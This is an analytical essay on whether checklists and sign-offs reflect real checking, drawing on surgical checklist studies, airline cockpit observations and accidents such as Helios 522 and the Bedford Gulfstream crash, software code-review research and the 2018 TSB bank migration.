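If empty checklists explain the Ontario results, patients should do better when the team completes the list, and several studies have found this. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* (Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by van Klei and colleagues at a Dutch hospital. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 when the team completed the checklist, 1.09 when they completed part of it and 1.16 when they completed none of it. Only the odds ratio for full completion differs clearly from 1.

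Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, found a similar pattern for complications among 6,714 patients at five hospitals. Teams completed at least one part of the checklist in 96.7% of cases but all of it in only 62.1%. The odds of complications were 43% lower when teams completed the whole checklist (odds ratio 0.57), but there was no difference in deaths. The researchers calculated that hospitals could prevent 14% of complications if teams always completed the checklist.

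That calculation is right only if completing the checklist causes the better results. Teams may find the checklist easier to complete in calm, planned operations, where patients are at lower risk anyway. In Ontario, emergency patients were more than six times as likely to die as the average patient. Well-organised teams may also be better at both checklists and surgery. A bad outcome may sometimes prevent completion, since a patient who dies on the operating table may never get a sign-out, and a sudden haemorrhage can make everyone forget to do one.

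The Dutch figures strongly suggest this. Urbach and colleagues quote a different set from the same study, apparently from before any adjustment for differences between patients. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds ratios for death are 0.23 with a complete checklist, 1.16 with a partial one and 1.57 with none. Leaving the form blank is very unlikely to have raised the odds of death by 57%. Those patients were probably sicker to begin with, and if so, those with completed forms were probably healthier. Adjustment lowered the 1.57 to 1.16 and nearly doubled the 0.23, but it can correct only for differences that the hospital recorded.

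In *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, Thomas, Weiser and colleagues compared deaths after emergency laparotomy, in which surgeons open the abdomen urgently. The odds of dying within 30 days were 40% lower for patients whose teams used the checklist than for those whose teams did not (odds ratio 0.60). Because all the operations were emergencies, a mixture of planned and urgent surgery can't explain the difference. It could still arise because better hospitals are more likely to use checklists.

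A completed form may not mean that staff did the checks. Bekos and colleagues reviewed 103 operations in Vienna and found a checklist in 93% of the charts, but only 22% of those checklists were complete. They had not observed the operations, and they thought it "highly unlikely" that staff had ticked items without following the routine. Video from Copenhagen and Belgium suggests otherwise. If staff also completed many of the forms in such studies without doing the checks, either those patients did well for some other reason, or real checks help more than the averages suggest.

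Haynes and Gawande largely accept that the teams most able to improve are also the ones most likely to use a checklist well, but they reply that even motivated teams need tools. This is reasonable, but it makes their case hard to test. If every failure is explained by people not using the checklist, no result could count against it. A fair test would have to record how well teams used the checklist before anyone knew how the patients fared.

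### Later reviews, and Scotland's mandate

Reviews of the wider literature have not settled the question. One review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found fewer complications in poorly resourced hospitals but no apparent benefit in developed countries. In several of the studies, deaths fell but complications did not, which is odd if the checklist saves lives by preventing complications.

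More recent reviews cover a wider range of interventions. *Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (2025) classified 575 studies of attempts to improve surgery. Changes to the system, including memory aids for staff, generally improved outcomes more than education and policy did. This is mildly encouraging for checklists and less so for mandates, but the categories are too broad to estimate the effect of either. Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi (2026), in *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, found 18 randomised trials in the countries where the pilot results had been most promising. The intervention reduced deaths in four of them, but none of those four tested a surgical checklist.

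The best counterexample to Ontario is Scotland, which also made the checklist compulsory but introduced it with careful support as part of a national safety programme. Haynes and Gawande report that deaths among surgical inpatients fell by 39% during the programme, with no such change among patients admitted without surgery. A general improvement in hospital care is therefore an unlikely explanation, but surgery may have improved for reasons unrelated to the checklist, and the programme included other measures. Haynes and Gawande make a similar argument from a voluntary programme in South Carolina, where only the hospitals that finished the training improved. Scotland's result is more useful here because it shows that a large fall in deaths can coincide with a mandate. In England, the health service made the checklist compulsory early but gave hospitals little help with it. Haynes and Gawande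 say that hospitals there documented the checklist at very high rates but were inconsistent in using it in a way that mattered for patients.

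## Why do experienced pilots answer checklist items without looking?

Airline pilots rarely skip checklist items, as surgical teams often do, but they sometimes give the expected answer without looking at the switch. An ordinary paper checklist leaves no record of this, so researchers have to study the problem by sitting behind the pilots and watching.

For the NASA report *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit. He studied each airline's manual beforehand and noted every departure from it that he could see, however small. The researchers call these departures deviations, not errors, because a pilot sometimes had good reason to put another task first.

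### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 a flight. Of these, 314 concerned operating the aircraft and 391 concerned monitoring, the pilots' duty to watch the aircraft and each other. The other 194 concerned checklists and fell into six types.

| Checklist deviation | Number | Noticed and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used the list as a do-list, without first completing the flow | 48 | 1 |
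| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Left an item out, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Began the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the checklist | 13 | 10 |

The most common deviation was using the checklist to set items instead of to check them. All three airlines used flow-then-check, in which pilots first set the items (the flow) and then verify them with the checklist. In 48 cases, a pilot skipped some or all of the flow and set the items while reading them out. Steps that were in the flow but not on the checklist could then be missed. At one airline, these included scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings during the descent.

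Berman and Dismukes give two examples of captains who answered checklist items without properly checking them. One answered "closed" to the item "doors" while looking down at his flight bag, although the panel showed that a cargo door was open. The first officer caught the mistake. The other was looking straight at a switch when he said it was on, but it was off.

The count of 43 is approximate because Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. A pilot can face a panel without looking at it, or glance at a switch without turning his head. The operating-room studies had a similar weakness.

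Pilots still performed far better than the surgical teams, who covered about half their items in several of the studies. At one airline, the checklists for a flight contained 197 challenges and responses. The average of 3.2 checklist deviations a flight is about 1.6 for every 100 of these. Because a pilot can get each one wrong in several ways, Dismukes and Berman conclude that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%.

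Some crews followed checklists much more strictly than others. Berman saw no more than two deviations on 31 flights, and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews with many deviations before takeoff also tended to have many afterwards, which suggests that habits differed as well as circumstances. Experience made little difference. Captains made about as many deviations as first officers, and pilots in their first year in a job and aircraft type made no more than the rest. But the airlines hired only pilots with substantial experience, so the study can't show how novices behave.

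Pilots and others corrected only 18% of all deviations. They corrected 35% of those in operating the aircraft, 14% in checklists and 6% in monitoring. Somebody corrected only one of the 113 cases in which a pilot failed to make a required verification, such as confirming the altitude the other pilot had just entered. Crews caught about half of the wrongly set systems, perhaps because a wrong setting may appear on a display, while a skipped verification leaves no visible sign. Other researchers have found higher correction rates, 36% on ordinary flights and 63% in a simulator, perhaps partly because they did not record such trivial lapses.

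Rank mattered too. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers at the controls, while first officers caught 12.1% of those made by captains. From the jumpseat, Berman could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. A first officer who points out every harmless lapse may make the cockpit tense, and pilots in earlier simulator research most often said they had kept quiet because the error was too minor to need intervention.

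Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights, and 89% had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. About 2% led to further errors, and 9% left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. Only five of the deviations in that last group involved checklists. We should expect this, because failing to look at a correctly set switch does no harm.

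Answering without looking is dangerous when the switch is in the wrong position. The wrong setting and the skipped check can have a common cause, because a pilot who believes he has set a switch has less reason to look at it again. In some cases where a system was wrongly set, the item was on the checklist, so the crew had missed it twice. On one Boeing 737, the first officer forgot to put the cabin pressure system into flight mode, and the crew then went through two checklists that covered the panel without noticing the mistake.

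### Helios Flight 522

A similar mistake killed 121 people on 14 August 2005. A Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, in Cyprus, for Prague with its cabin pressure selector on manual, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The automatic setting would have kept the cabin air breathable as the aircraft climbed. The pilots should have reset the selector during their preflight procedures, but they missed it then and again on the checklists before engine start and after takeoff.

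During the climb, a horn warned the pilots that the cabin air was becoming too thin. The same horn is used on the ground to warn that the aircraft is not correctly set for takeoff. The pilots had heard it used that way in routine tests, and they apparently took it for the takeoff warning. As the aircraft passed 16,000 feet, the captain radioed the company about this warning and a fault in the equipment cooling, which the low pressure had caused. The passengers' oxygen masks dropped at 18,200 feet. Radio contact ended as the aircraft climbed through 28,900 feet. The autopilot levelled off at about 34,000 feet and followed the programmed route.

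Two Greek fighter pilots flew up to the aircraft and saw one of its pilots apparently unconscious, but could not see the other. After about three hours at cruising height, the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing everyone on board.

Berman and Dismukes begin their article by imagining what happened in the cockpit. The captain has already glanced over the panel when he hears the item "pressurization". He looks at the landing altitude dial on the same panel and answers "set". After takeoff he sees that the pressure gauge has moved off zero, and when the item comes up again he remembers this and answers "checked". He has looked at something both times, but never properly at the selector. Nobody knows whether the real pilots did the same, but the scene shows how a conscientious pilot could give two wrong answers if one vague word covers several settings.

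### How a practised check loses its attention

Immanuel Barshi, a NASA psychologist, explains in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation that experts work quickly and smoothly because they no longer need to think about each action. A driver with years of practice changes gear without deciding to. Pilots run the same checklists so often that hearing an item can be enough to prompt the answer, whatever the position of the switch. To check properly, a pilot has to return to the slow, effortful attention that practice has otherwise made unnecessary. Dismukes and Berman add that reading a familiar list line by line feels cumbersome, and that crews are often in a hurry when they do it.

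A pilot may look at the switch and still miss a wrong setting, because people tend to see what they expect. He expects the setting to be correct because he has just set the switch himself, and because it has been correct on nearly every earlier flight. If his eyes rest on the switch for less than about three tenths of a second, he can't take in enough to correct that expectation. Barshi reports that NASA researchers who tracked pilots' eyes found that the pilots sometimes did not look, and sometimes looked without seeing, but he doesn't say how often.

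Pilots can also answer from memory. A pilot who flies several times a day may clearly remember setting a switch that he actually set on the previous flight. Answering from memory weakens flow-then-check, because the pilot has looked only once, during the flow. Airlines' written procedures are often unclear about whether he must look again.

Interruptions cause a different kind of failure, in which the pilot means to do something and never does it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, analysed 1,299 reports about airline operations submitted to NASA's incident reporting system in 2001 and found 75 memory failures by pilots. In 74 of these, pilots forgot to do something they had intended to do, and in the other, the pilot misremembered information.

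In a practised routine, finishing one step reminds the pilot to begin the next. After an interruption, nothing may remind the pilot to go back, and the surroundings may even suggest that the step is already done. Thirteen of the reports described crews who landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to change radio frequency and call the control tower. Controllers normally tell crews to change frequency at once, but these crews had been told to do it later in the approach, when the instruction no longer served as a reminder. Most realised this only after landing, when they reached for the radio to call the ground controller. Such reports are voluntary, so they can't show how often pilots forget, and the researchers had to infer the causes from short accounts.

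An interruption helped cause one of the worst checklist accidents, at Detroit in 1987. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes how the crew of an MD-80 airliner had many distractions on the way to the runway. They did not set the flaps and skipped the taxi checklist, the only remaining list with a flaps item. The first officer then read the next list as though the taxi checklist were complete. The takeoff warning, which should have alerted them, did not work. The aircraft crashed just after takeoff, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground.

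Finally, pilots get no reward for looking when they almost never find anything wrong. They feel the bounce of a bad landing, but they usually get no sign that they answered without looking, because the switch was right anyway. Skipping the look saves a second each time and does no apparent harm. Dismukes and Berman think pilots' habits can decay this way for years without the pilots noticing.

One callout in their study shows how this may happen. The monitoring pilot must announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and a chime sounds at about the same moment. Pilots left out the call, or made it only after the chime, 137 times, about a third of the time by the researchers' estimate. The chime is so reliable that the call seems unnecessary, but the call is needed most when a pilot has set the automatic system wrongly, because the chime may not sound. Reliance on the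 chime is probably not the whole explanation, since pilots have only a few seconds to make the call and are often busy.

Dismukes and Berman describe their explanations as somewhat speculative. They did not interview the crews, so they could rarely tell a deliberate shortcut from a lapse. They blame hurry for many deviations, yet crews on the 15 late flights made no more deviations than the others. This is weak evidence against their explanation, because so few flights were late and a crew can be rushed on a flight that leaves on time. Their account of automatic answers is more convincing because it explains, as laziness does not, how a pilot could look directly at a switch and misreport it, as the captain did.

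### When the list is at fault

Degani and Wiener had described many of the same deviations about twenty years earlier. In their field study, crews combined several items into one challenge and response, used lists meant for verifying completed steps as instructions for performing them, and mistook wrongly set items for correct ones. Crews also left checklists unfinished, often after an interruption. Degani and Wiener attributed some of these problems to checklist design, and also examined the effects of airline mergers and pressure to keep flights moving.

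Many airlines revised their checklists in response. Dismukes and Berman had the impression that checklist design had improved considerably by the time of their own study, but they still saw most of the old deviations. Better design may have made these less common.

Some design faults also remained. At one airline, the answer to "hydraulics" was "set and checked", which required looking at the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front. Some pilots gave the full answer after looking only overhead. Another airline's approach checklist included telling the flight attendants to sit down, which the crew could not do until later in the approach, so they had to stop partway through the list and remember to return to it. The airline corrected the list during the study.

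One checklist repeated nearly everything in the flow before it, and pilots may have found it simpler to do the work once, while reading. In another case, most crews did the descent items as they read them from the checklist, although the procedure called for doing them first and then checking them against the list. Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that the procedure might not suit the conditions in which crews had to carry it out.

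### The Gulfstream at Bedford

Pilots can also stop making a check altogether. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet crashed while trying to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its controls locked. In *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the attempt.

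A gust lock holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still so that the wind can't damage them. The Gulfstream's checklists required the crew to release the lock when starting the engines and then to move each control as far as it would go in both directions. The pilots did neither. The cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the aircraft reaching the runway.

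They then continued past several warnings. As the aircraft turned onto the runway, they saw a message that the rudder had reached a limit. They discussed it briefly and carried on, as the manual allowed. The pilot at the controls could not push the throttles fully forward, so he switched on the automatic throttle, which moved them a little further. Under the full manual, pilots were to confirm at 60 knots that the elevators, which raise the nose, could move freely. The shortened checklist in the cockpit did not include that note.

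One second after his colleague told him to raise the nose, the pilot said that the lock was on. He repeated it six times in the next 13 seconds. The crew began to brake about ten seconds after his first remark but did not reduce power until four seconds later. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft could have stopped on the paved surface if the crew had abandoned the takeoff as late as about 11 seconds after his first remark. The aircraft left the runway at 151 knots, came to rest in a ravine and burned, and all seven people on board died.

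A mechanical link between the lock and the throttles should have made the attempt impossible. Gulfstream had meant it to stop the throttles after six degrees of travel, but on nine similar aircraft investigators could push them three to four times as far. The company had used a review of engineering drawings to show that the design met the rules, and nobody had tested the mechanism. Even a careful review of the drawings could not have revealed how far a pilot could push the throttles.

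The NTSB also examined data from the aircraft's earlier flights and found that the crew had not made a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The investigators called this intentional, habitual noncompliance. This evidence is stronger than an observer's in one respect, because the instruments recorded how the controls moved regardless of what anyone said. However, the crew may have made partial checks before some of those takeoffs, so the figure does not mean that they almost never touched the controls.

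The habit may have developed gradually. A pilot who had flown with the man at the controls two or three times, several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete control check before every flight, though without reading from a list. Either he later stopped doing the check or he was more careful in front of an outsider. According to AOPA's *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked*, the two pilots had flown together for 12 years. The airline crews Berman watched on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, against 14.2 for other crews, so familiarity usually seems to help. But two people who always fly together can get used to leaving out the same step. An outside auditor approved the operator's safety system in 2012 without watching a flight, because none was scheduled during the audit.

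After the accident, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common such omissions were. *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) gives the results for 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made an incomplete control check before 15.62% of the flights and none before 2.03%. The Bedford crew was therefore an extreme case, but more than one flight in six took off without the full check.

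The accident had only a small effect on other pilots, so knowing that a skipped check has killed someone is evidently not enough to make pilots do the check. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report, but by the end of 2015 the monthly rate was back to about 2%. The earlier average included an unusually bad month, January 2013, at 6.29%, so part of the drop may not have been a response to the crash. The combined rate of incomplete and missing checks was 17.66% before the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

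The true rate across business aviation may be higher. The count included only aircraft in programmes that monitor flight data, which about 1% of business operators had, and those operators were probably more careful than most. Some incomplete checks may reflect confusion about the requirement, because manufacturers describe the check differently. The NBAA attributed the results mainly to complacency and poor discipline, although its data can't show why a control did not move far enough.

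Bedford and Helios call for different remedies. The Helios pilots missed a wrong setting on a panel that their procedures told them to check, so a more clearly worded checklist item might have helped them. The Bedford pilots habitually skipped their checklists, so better wording could not have helped them.

### Making the pilot look

Several practices are meant to make pilots look at what they are confirming. One first officer in Dismukes and Berman's study pointed at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out, which drew both pilots' eyes to it and slowed the pace a little. Some airlines similarly require one pilot to point to a new altitude setting and the other to confirm it aloud. Another first officer entered a change in the flight computer and then paused until the captain had looked. The captain then did the same, and the crew checked every later entry this way. These are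 examples of good practice, but Dismukes and Berman did not measure how many errors pointing or pausing prevents.

Checklists can also require more specific answers. "Set" and "checked" fit any position of the switch, but a pilot who gives a number or a named position is claiming a particular setting. During the study, one airline replaced the item "pressurization", answered "checked", with "bleeds and packs", answered "on and auto". The new item names the switches that supply and condition the cabin air, but it still doesn't direct pilots to the pressure gauges. Dismukes and Berman suggest adding a separate item that pilots would answer with the position of the pressure selector or the reading on the gauge. That would lengthen the list and give pilots more chances to skip an item.

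A specific answer is most useful when it changes from flight to flight. Pilots can learn to recite "down, three green" for the landing gear as easily as "set", because it is the right answer on every normal landing. It is harder to give a pressure reading that varies without looking at the gauge.

Pilots can guard against interruptions by leaving themselves a reminder. Barshi describes pilots who keep a finger on the last completed item, or wedge the checklist card between the throttles until they can return to it. Some pilots prefer to restart the list, though there isn't always time. A reminder works only if the pilot sees it at the right moment. Berman saw several pilots turn on the taxi light to mark that they had received clearance to land, but only one habitually checked the light at a fixed point in the approach.

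Training could restore the missing reward. Dismukes and Berman suggest programming simulators with unexpected faults that a careful check would reveal, or secretly asking one pilot to make a mistake for the other to catch. Pilots would then find out when they had stopped really checking, which they almost never learn on ordinary flights.

### Checklists that sense the switch

Electronic checklists do part of the looking for pilots. On the Boeing 777, sensors detect the position of many switches, and the checklist line for each of these turns green only if the switch is set correctly. This makes the sensed items a real check, because a wrong setting keeps the line from turning green even if a pilot says "set" from habit. The display also keeps the crew's place after an interruption and does not show the list as complete until every item is done.

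Boorman, who worked for Boeing, estimated how many accidents such a system might have prevented. Two Boeing employees examined 81 accidents from 1978 to 2001 in which checklist errors might have played a part. For each one, they estimated the probability that such an error had occurred and multiplied it by the probability that an electronic list would then have prevented the accident. For example, probabilities of 50% and 80% would count as 0.4 of a prevented accident.

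| Type of electronic checklist | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| No sensors and no link to the aircraft's warning system | 8.3 |
| The Boeing 777 system, with both | 15.2 |
| The same, with an alert for an incomplete takeoff or landing checklist | 19.5 |

Boorman concedes that the two analysts were not impartial and that nobody had tested their estimates by experiment. The figures also combine the effects of the sensors and the link to the warning system, so they can't show how much sensing alone would achieve. The Detroit case is easier to judge because the 777 system always displays the next unfinished list. The first officer would have seen the taxi checklist, with its flaps item incomplete, when he asked for the one after it.

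But the crew has to call up the display. Boorman acknowledged that the 777 system would not stop a crew from skipping every checklist before takeoff. Barshi later reported that some 777 crews had rolled onto the runway with the flaps retracted, sometimes with the screen still showing the checklist for after engine start. On the newer 787, Boeing linked the checklist to satellite navigation, so the takeoff checklist appears automatically when the aircraft nears the start of the runway. Sensors still don't cover every item, and flaps can be in a valid takeoff position that is wrong for that particular takeoff.

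Dismukes and Berman warn that pilots may rely on the green lines and take less care over the flow. They could not test this, because only one of their 60 flights had an electronic checklist. The missed altitude calls suggest the concern is reasonable, since pilots often relied on a dependable chime instead of making those calls. A crew that relies on sensors may also be out of practice when the electronic checklist is unavailable and they have to use paper.

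## What does sign-off certify in software?

Sensors can confirm part of the checklist on a Boeing 777 because a machine can read the position of a switch. Software should be even easier to check this way, since a computer can run the finished work and compare the result with the correct one. Yet many software sign-offs rest on somebody's word. A team declares a feature done, a colleague approves a code change, and a manager or board approves the release. Software tools can record who gave each approval and when, but not whether that person examined the work.

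### The team's own list

Kopczyńska, Ochodek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Benefits And Problems Related to Using Definition of Done*, surveyed 137 people in 45 countries about a recent project that had a definition of done, and 93% called it valuable. Nine in ten said it helped ensure that the team did the work besides programming, such as code review and manual testing. Most also reported problems with it.

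| Problem with the definition of done | Projects where it arose | Projects where it did significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Team members understood it differently | 76% | 40% |
| Items were hard or slow to verify | 75% | 27% |
| Items were imprecise | 70% | 47% |
| Items were impossible to verify | 65% | 30% |
| Team members ignored some or all items | 59% | 43% |
| The list kept growing out of control | 52% | 41% |
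| Items were impossible to satisfy | 46% | 38% |

Of the survey's figures, the 59% comes closest to measuring box-ticking, but not very close. It counts a project where someone skipped one item once the same as a project where the whole team ignored the list for a year. The question was also about skipping items, not ticking them without doing them. Respondents described their own projects from memory. They came from personal contacts and online groups for enthusiasts of this way of working, and another 139 people started the survey without finishing it.

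Evidence about box-ticking in definitions of done is thin. Much of the earlier literature that Kopczyńska and colleagues reviewed describes single companies or the writers' own experience. Their own survey, unlike the Copenhagen video study, did not compare ticked items with the state of the work.

Some items are worded so loosely that they would be easy to tick without checking. Twenty-four respondents shared their definitions, which contained 143 items in total. Tests were the most common subject, with 29 items, followed by code review and feature-specific requirements, with 15 each. An item such as "Deployed to development environment" is easy to verify because anyone can look, but "Documentation is completed" is as vague as a pilot's checklist response of "set". Three items required only that coding be complete, a claim people learned to distrust when they began asking whether work was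 "DONE-done".

Respondents whose team members ignored the list were somewhat less likely to say that it improved quality or reduced the number of faults released. The correlations between problems and benefits were weak to moderate, at most 0.33 in size. They may also reflect mood, since someone annoyed with careless colleagues may judge the whole practice harshly.

### Reviewed or discussed?

Thirteen of the 143 items required a code review, often by at least one other person. A review leaves better records than most checks, because it usually takes place in an online tool that keeps every comment. Older "inspections" were formal meetings where reviewers worked from a checklist, but modern reviews generally have no meeting or checklist. On Google's Chrome browser, a reviewer could approve a change by typing "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

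McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, used such records to distinguish coverage, the share of changes that went through review at all, from participation, how far anyone other than the author got involved. They examined four releases of three large open-source projects (Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images). For each component, or folder of code, they counted the faults that developers fixed in the six months after release.

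The researchers learned little from coverage alone. In Qt 5.0.0, every change had been reviewed in 222 of the 254 components that had faults after release, but the same was true of 90% of all components. Faults turned up in 18% of the fully reviewed components and 23% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. In the next release, Qt 5.1.0, the figures were 11% and 35%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. After they allowed for other influences, such as a component's size and its earlier faults, coverage helped to explain later faults in two of the four releases.

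To study participation, McIntosh and colleagues kept only the components with full review coverage, which would have passed a simple audit. They looked for three signs of an empty review: the author was the only person to approve the change, the change was approved at more than 200 lines of code an hour, or nobody else commented. Components with more undiscussed changes had more faults in all three releases that had enough data. Self-approval was linked to the number of faults in one release, and hasty approval in another. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five extra faults in a component whose authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. The researchers rounded fractions up, so the unrounded prediction could have been just over four.

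These signs are indirect. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing to criticise leaves the same record as one who types "lgtm" without opening the file. Haste is measured from when the author submits the change, so a reviewer who waits three days and then approves in ten seconds does not count as hasty.

Other studies have had similar findings. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) also examined reviewers' expertise and linked it to quality too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concluded that faults after release were less likely when more people took part in reviews and when the reviewers were experienced and knew the project.

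The most serious challenge came from *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020), which tried to repeat the result using the original Qt data, supplied by McIntosh, and added data from Chrome. Its model explained about 62% of the variation in faults in Qt 5.0 with the review measures and 61% without them. The apparent effect of each review measure also changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other measures were in the model. A component's size, authors and past faults predicted its faults much more reliably.

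Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the measures related to one another, and found no direct link between the review measures and later faults. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that had had faults before, and those files went on to have more. A lack of discussion may therefore be a sign of fault-prone code without causing the faults. McIntosh agreed, when they discussed the results with him, that the review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

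This doesn't show that code review is useless. Chrome required a review of every change, and Qt's developers reviewed 98% of the changes in release 5.0.0, leaving little unreviewed code for comparison. The studies also compared the traces that reviews leave, such as the number of comments, which is a poor measure of attention. But the replication weakens the case for any rule that accepts a review as real once it contains a comment. If managers made comments compulsory, reviewers could write them without checking the code, just as a nurse can tick a box without doing the check.

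### Boards that rarely refuse

Large organisations often require another approval before a change goes live, from a senior manager or a change advisory board, partly to prevent any one person from controlling a change from beginning to end. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery, with no evidence that it made failures rarer. DORA's explanation is that people so far from the work may not understand what a change will do. Slow approval also encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. DORA recommends review by colleagues while the work is under way, backed by automated tests.

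The finding has a weakness. DORA warns in its own guidance that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals, so the organisations with boards may have had more failures to begin with. A board that did some good could then still look useless in the comparison.

According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that such boards approved more than 90% of the major changes it reviewed for 2019, and some had not rejected any. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* adds that the FCA wondered whether the boards served more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. That would fit DORA's view that boards are good at telling people about changes and coordinating them.

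A high approval rate is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems. Out-Law News reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, about twice the rate for changes in general, so even a board that could foresee every incident would have approved the great majority of major changes. Teams may also withdraw or repair weak proposals before the meeting. To tell whether a board is really checking, we would need to know whether the changes it refuses are worse than the ones it approves, or whether it catches a fault planted in a proposal.

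### The TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, changed computer systems in April 2018. It collected far more approvals beforehand than an ordinary board gives, but the change still went badly wrong. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's systems. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run with 85 outside suppliers. Most of the move would happen over one weekend, after which TSB would have almost no way to return to the old systems.

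The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, later set out how TSB had decided it was ready. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) concerns the bank, and its *Final Notice* (2023) concerns TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca.

TSB had first planned to move in November 2017. That September it accepted that it would not be ready, and Abarca played a key part in the decision to wait. The bank then announced, almost a month before it had finished the new plan, that it would move in early 2018. The work soon fell behind again. The plan included 15 principles meant to reduce risk, and in January TSB's own risk department warned that a move in April would make three of them hard to keep.

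TSB's executives recorded their readiness in a grid of questions and stored the supporting evidence in an online data room. Each executive then signed a statement that their part of the bank was ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. They were part of a 972-page memo recommending that the move go ahead, which the board considered on 18 April. A board can learn little about any department from a form that every department can sign unaltered. The identical wording doesn't prove that nobody looked, though, since a standard form is a reasonable way to collect such statements.

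Abarca's extra paragraph relied on a letter SABIS sent on 5 April, after TSB asked for "comfort" that the platform would perform as agreed. SABIS replied that it was confident, although some tests were unfinished. It also referred to confirmations from the suppliers it considered critical, including some it was still expecting. The suppliers had attached caveats to their confirmations. The PRA found that these assurances were partly "statements of good intention or expectation" rather than reports of completed work.

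Abarca told the board that TSB could rely on the letter, but he had not found out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' claims. The board had little chance to judge for itself, because nobody had put the letter in its papers. The people in this apparent chain of checks were largely repeating the previous person's answer.

Abarca and his colleagues had reasons to look harder. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each of them. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults responsible, but TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job. Because SABIS belonged to the same group, TSB did not assess it as it would an outside company, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which carried out an independent review for the bank (Computer Weekly, *TSB neglected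 to assess capabilities of main IT provider*).

The tests also covered less than the board might have assumed. The new platform had two data centres, which were supposed to run together so that the bank could keep working if one failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the last weeks it accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. Staff made this decision informally, did not write it down and did not see it as a risk, so they never took it to a senior committee. The final test report arrived on the afternoon before the board met, and the accompanying memo did not point out that only one centre had been tested. After the move, errors in the way the two centres worked together cut off customers using the app or the website.

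TSB's engineers did run tests, so this part of the failure was not box-ticking. But they tested something different from what customers would use, like a pilot who checks the flap lever when the flaps have not moved.

The bank transferred its data successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but the services that depended on the data broke down. The problems affected online, mobile and telephone banking and all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. Williams (2019), in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reports that two million people were locked out of their accounts. The FCA fined the bank £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022). The PRA fined it another £18.9 million and fined Abarca £81,620.

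Slaughter and May concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds* reports that the firm acknowledged the board had asked pertinent questions but said the directors had failed to put certain "common sense challenges" to the executives. TSB's chairman replied that the review didn't give the full picture, and the board disputed some of its findings. IBM, which TSB called in to help with repairs, had already reported seeing no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, according to Computer Weekly.

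TSB did carry out checks. The bank had postponed the move once because it was not ready, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. The memo also contained opinions from the risk department and the internal auditors. But some of their reviews were narrow or might have gone out of date, and the PRA found no sign that anyone had discussed those limits with the board at the crucial moments. Better checks might not have prevented the breakdown. The faults involved configuration, capacity and programming, and the PRA says only that testing both data centres might have revealed some of them.

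### What a passing test proves

Automated tests remove much of the need to take a developer's word that a change works. In Gerrit, the review tool that Qt used, a team can require a change to pass tests before Gerrit merges it into the shared code. A program runs the tests and posts the result, so a developer can't report a pass out of habit.

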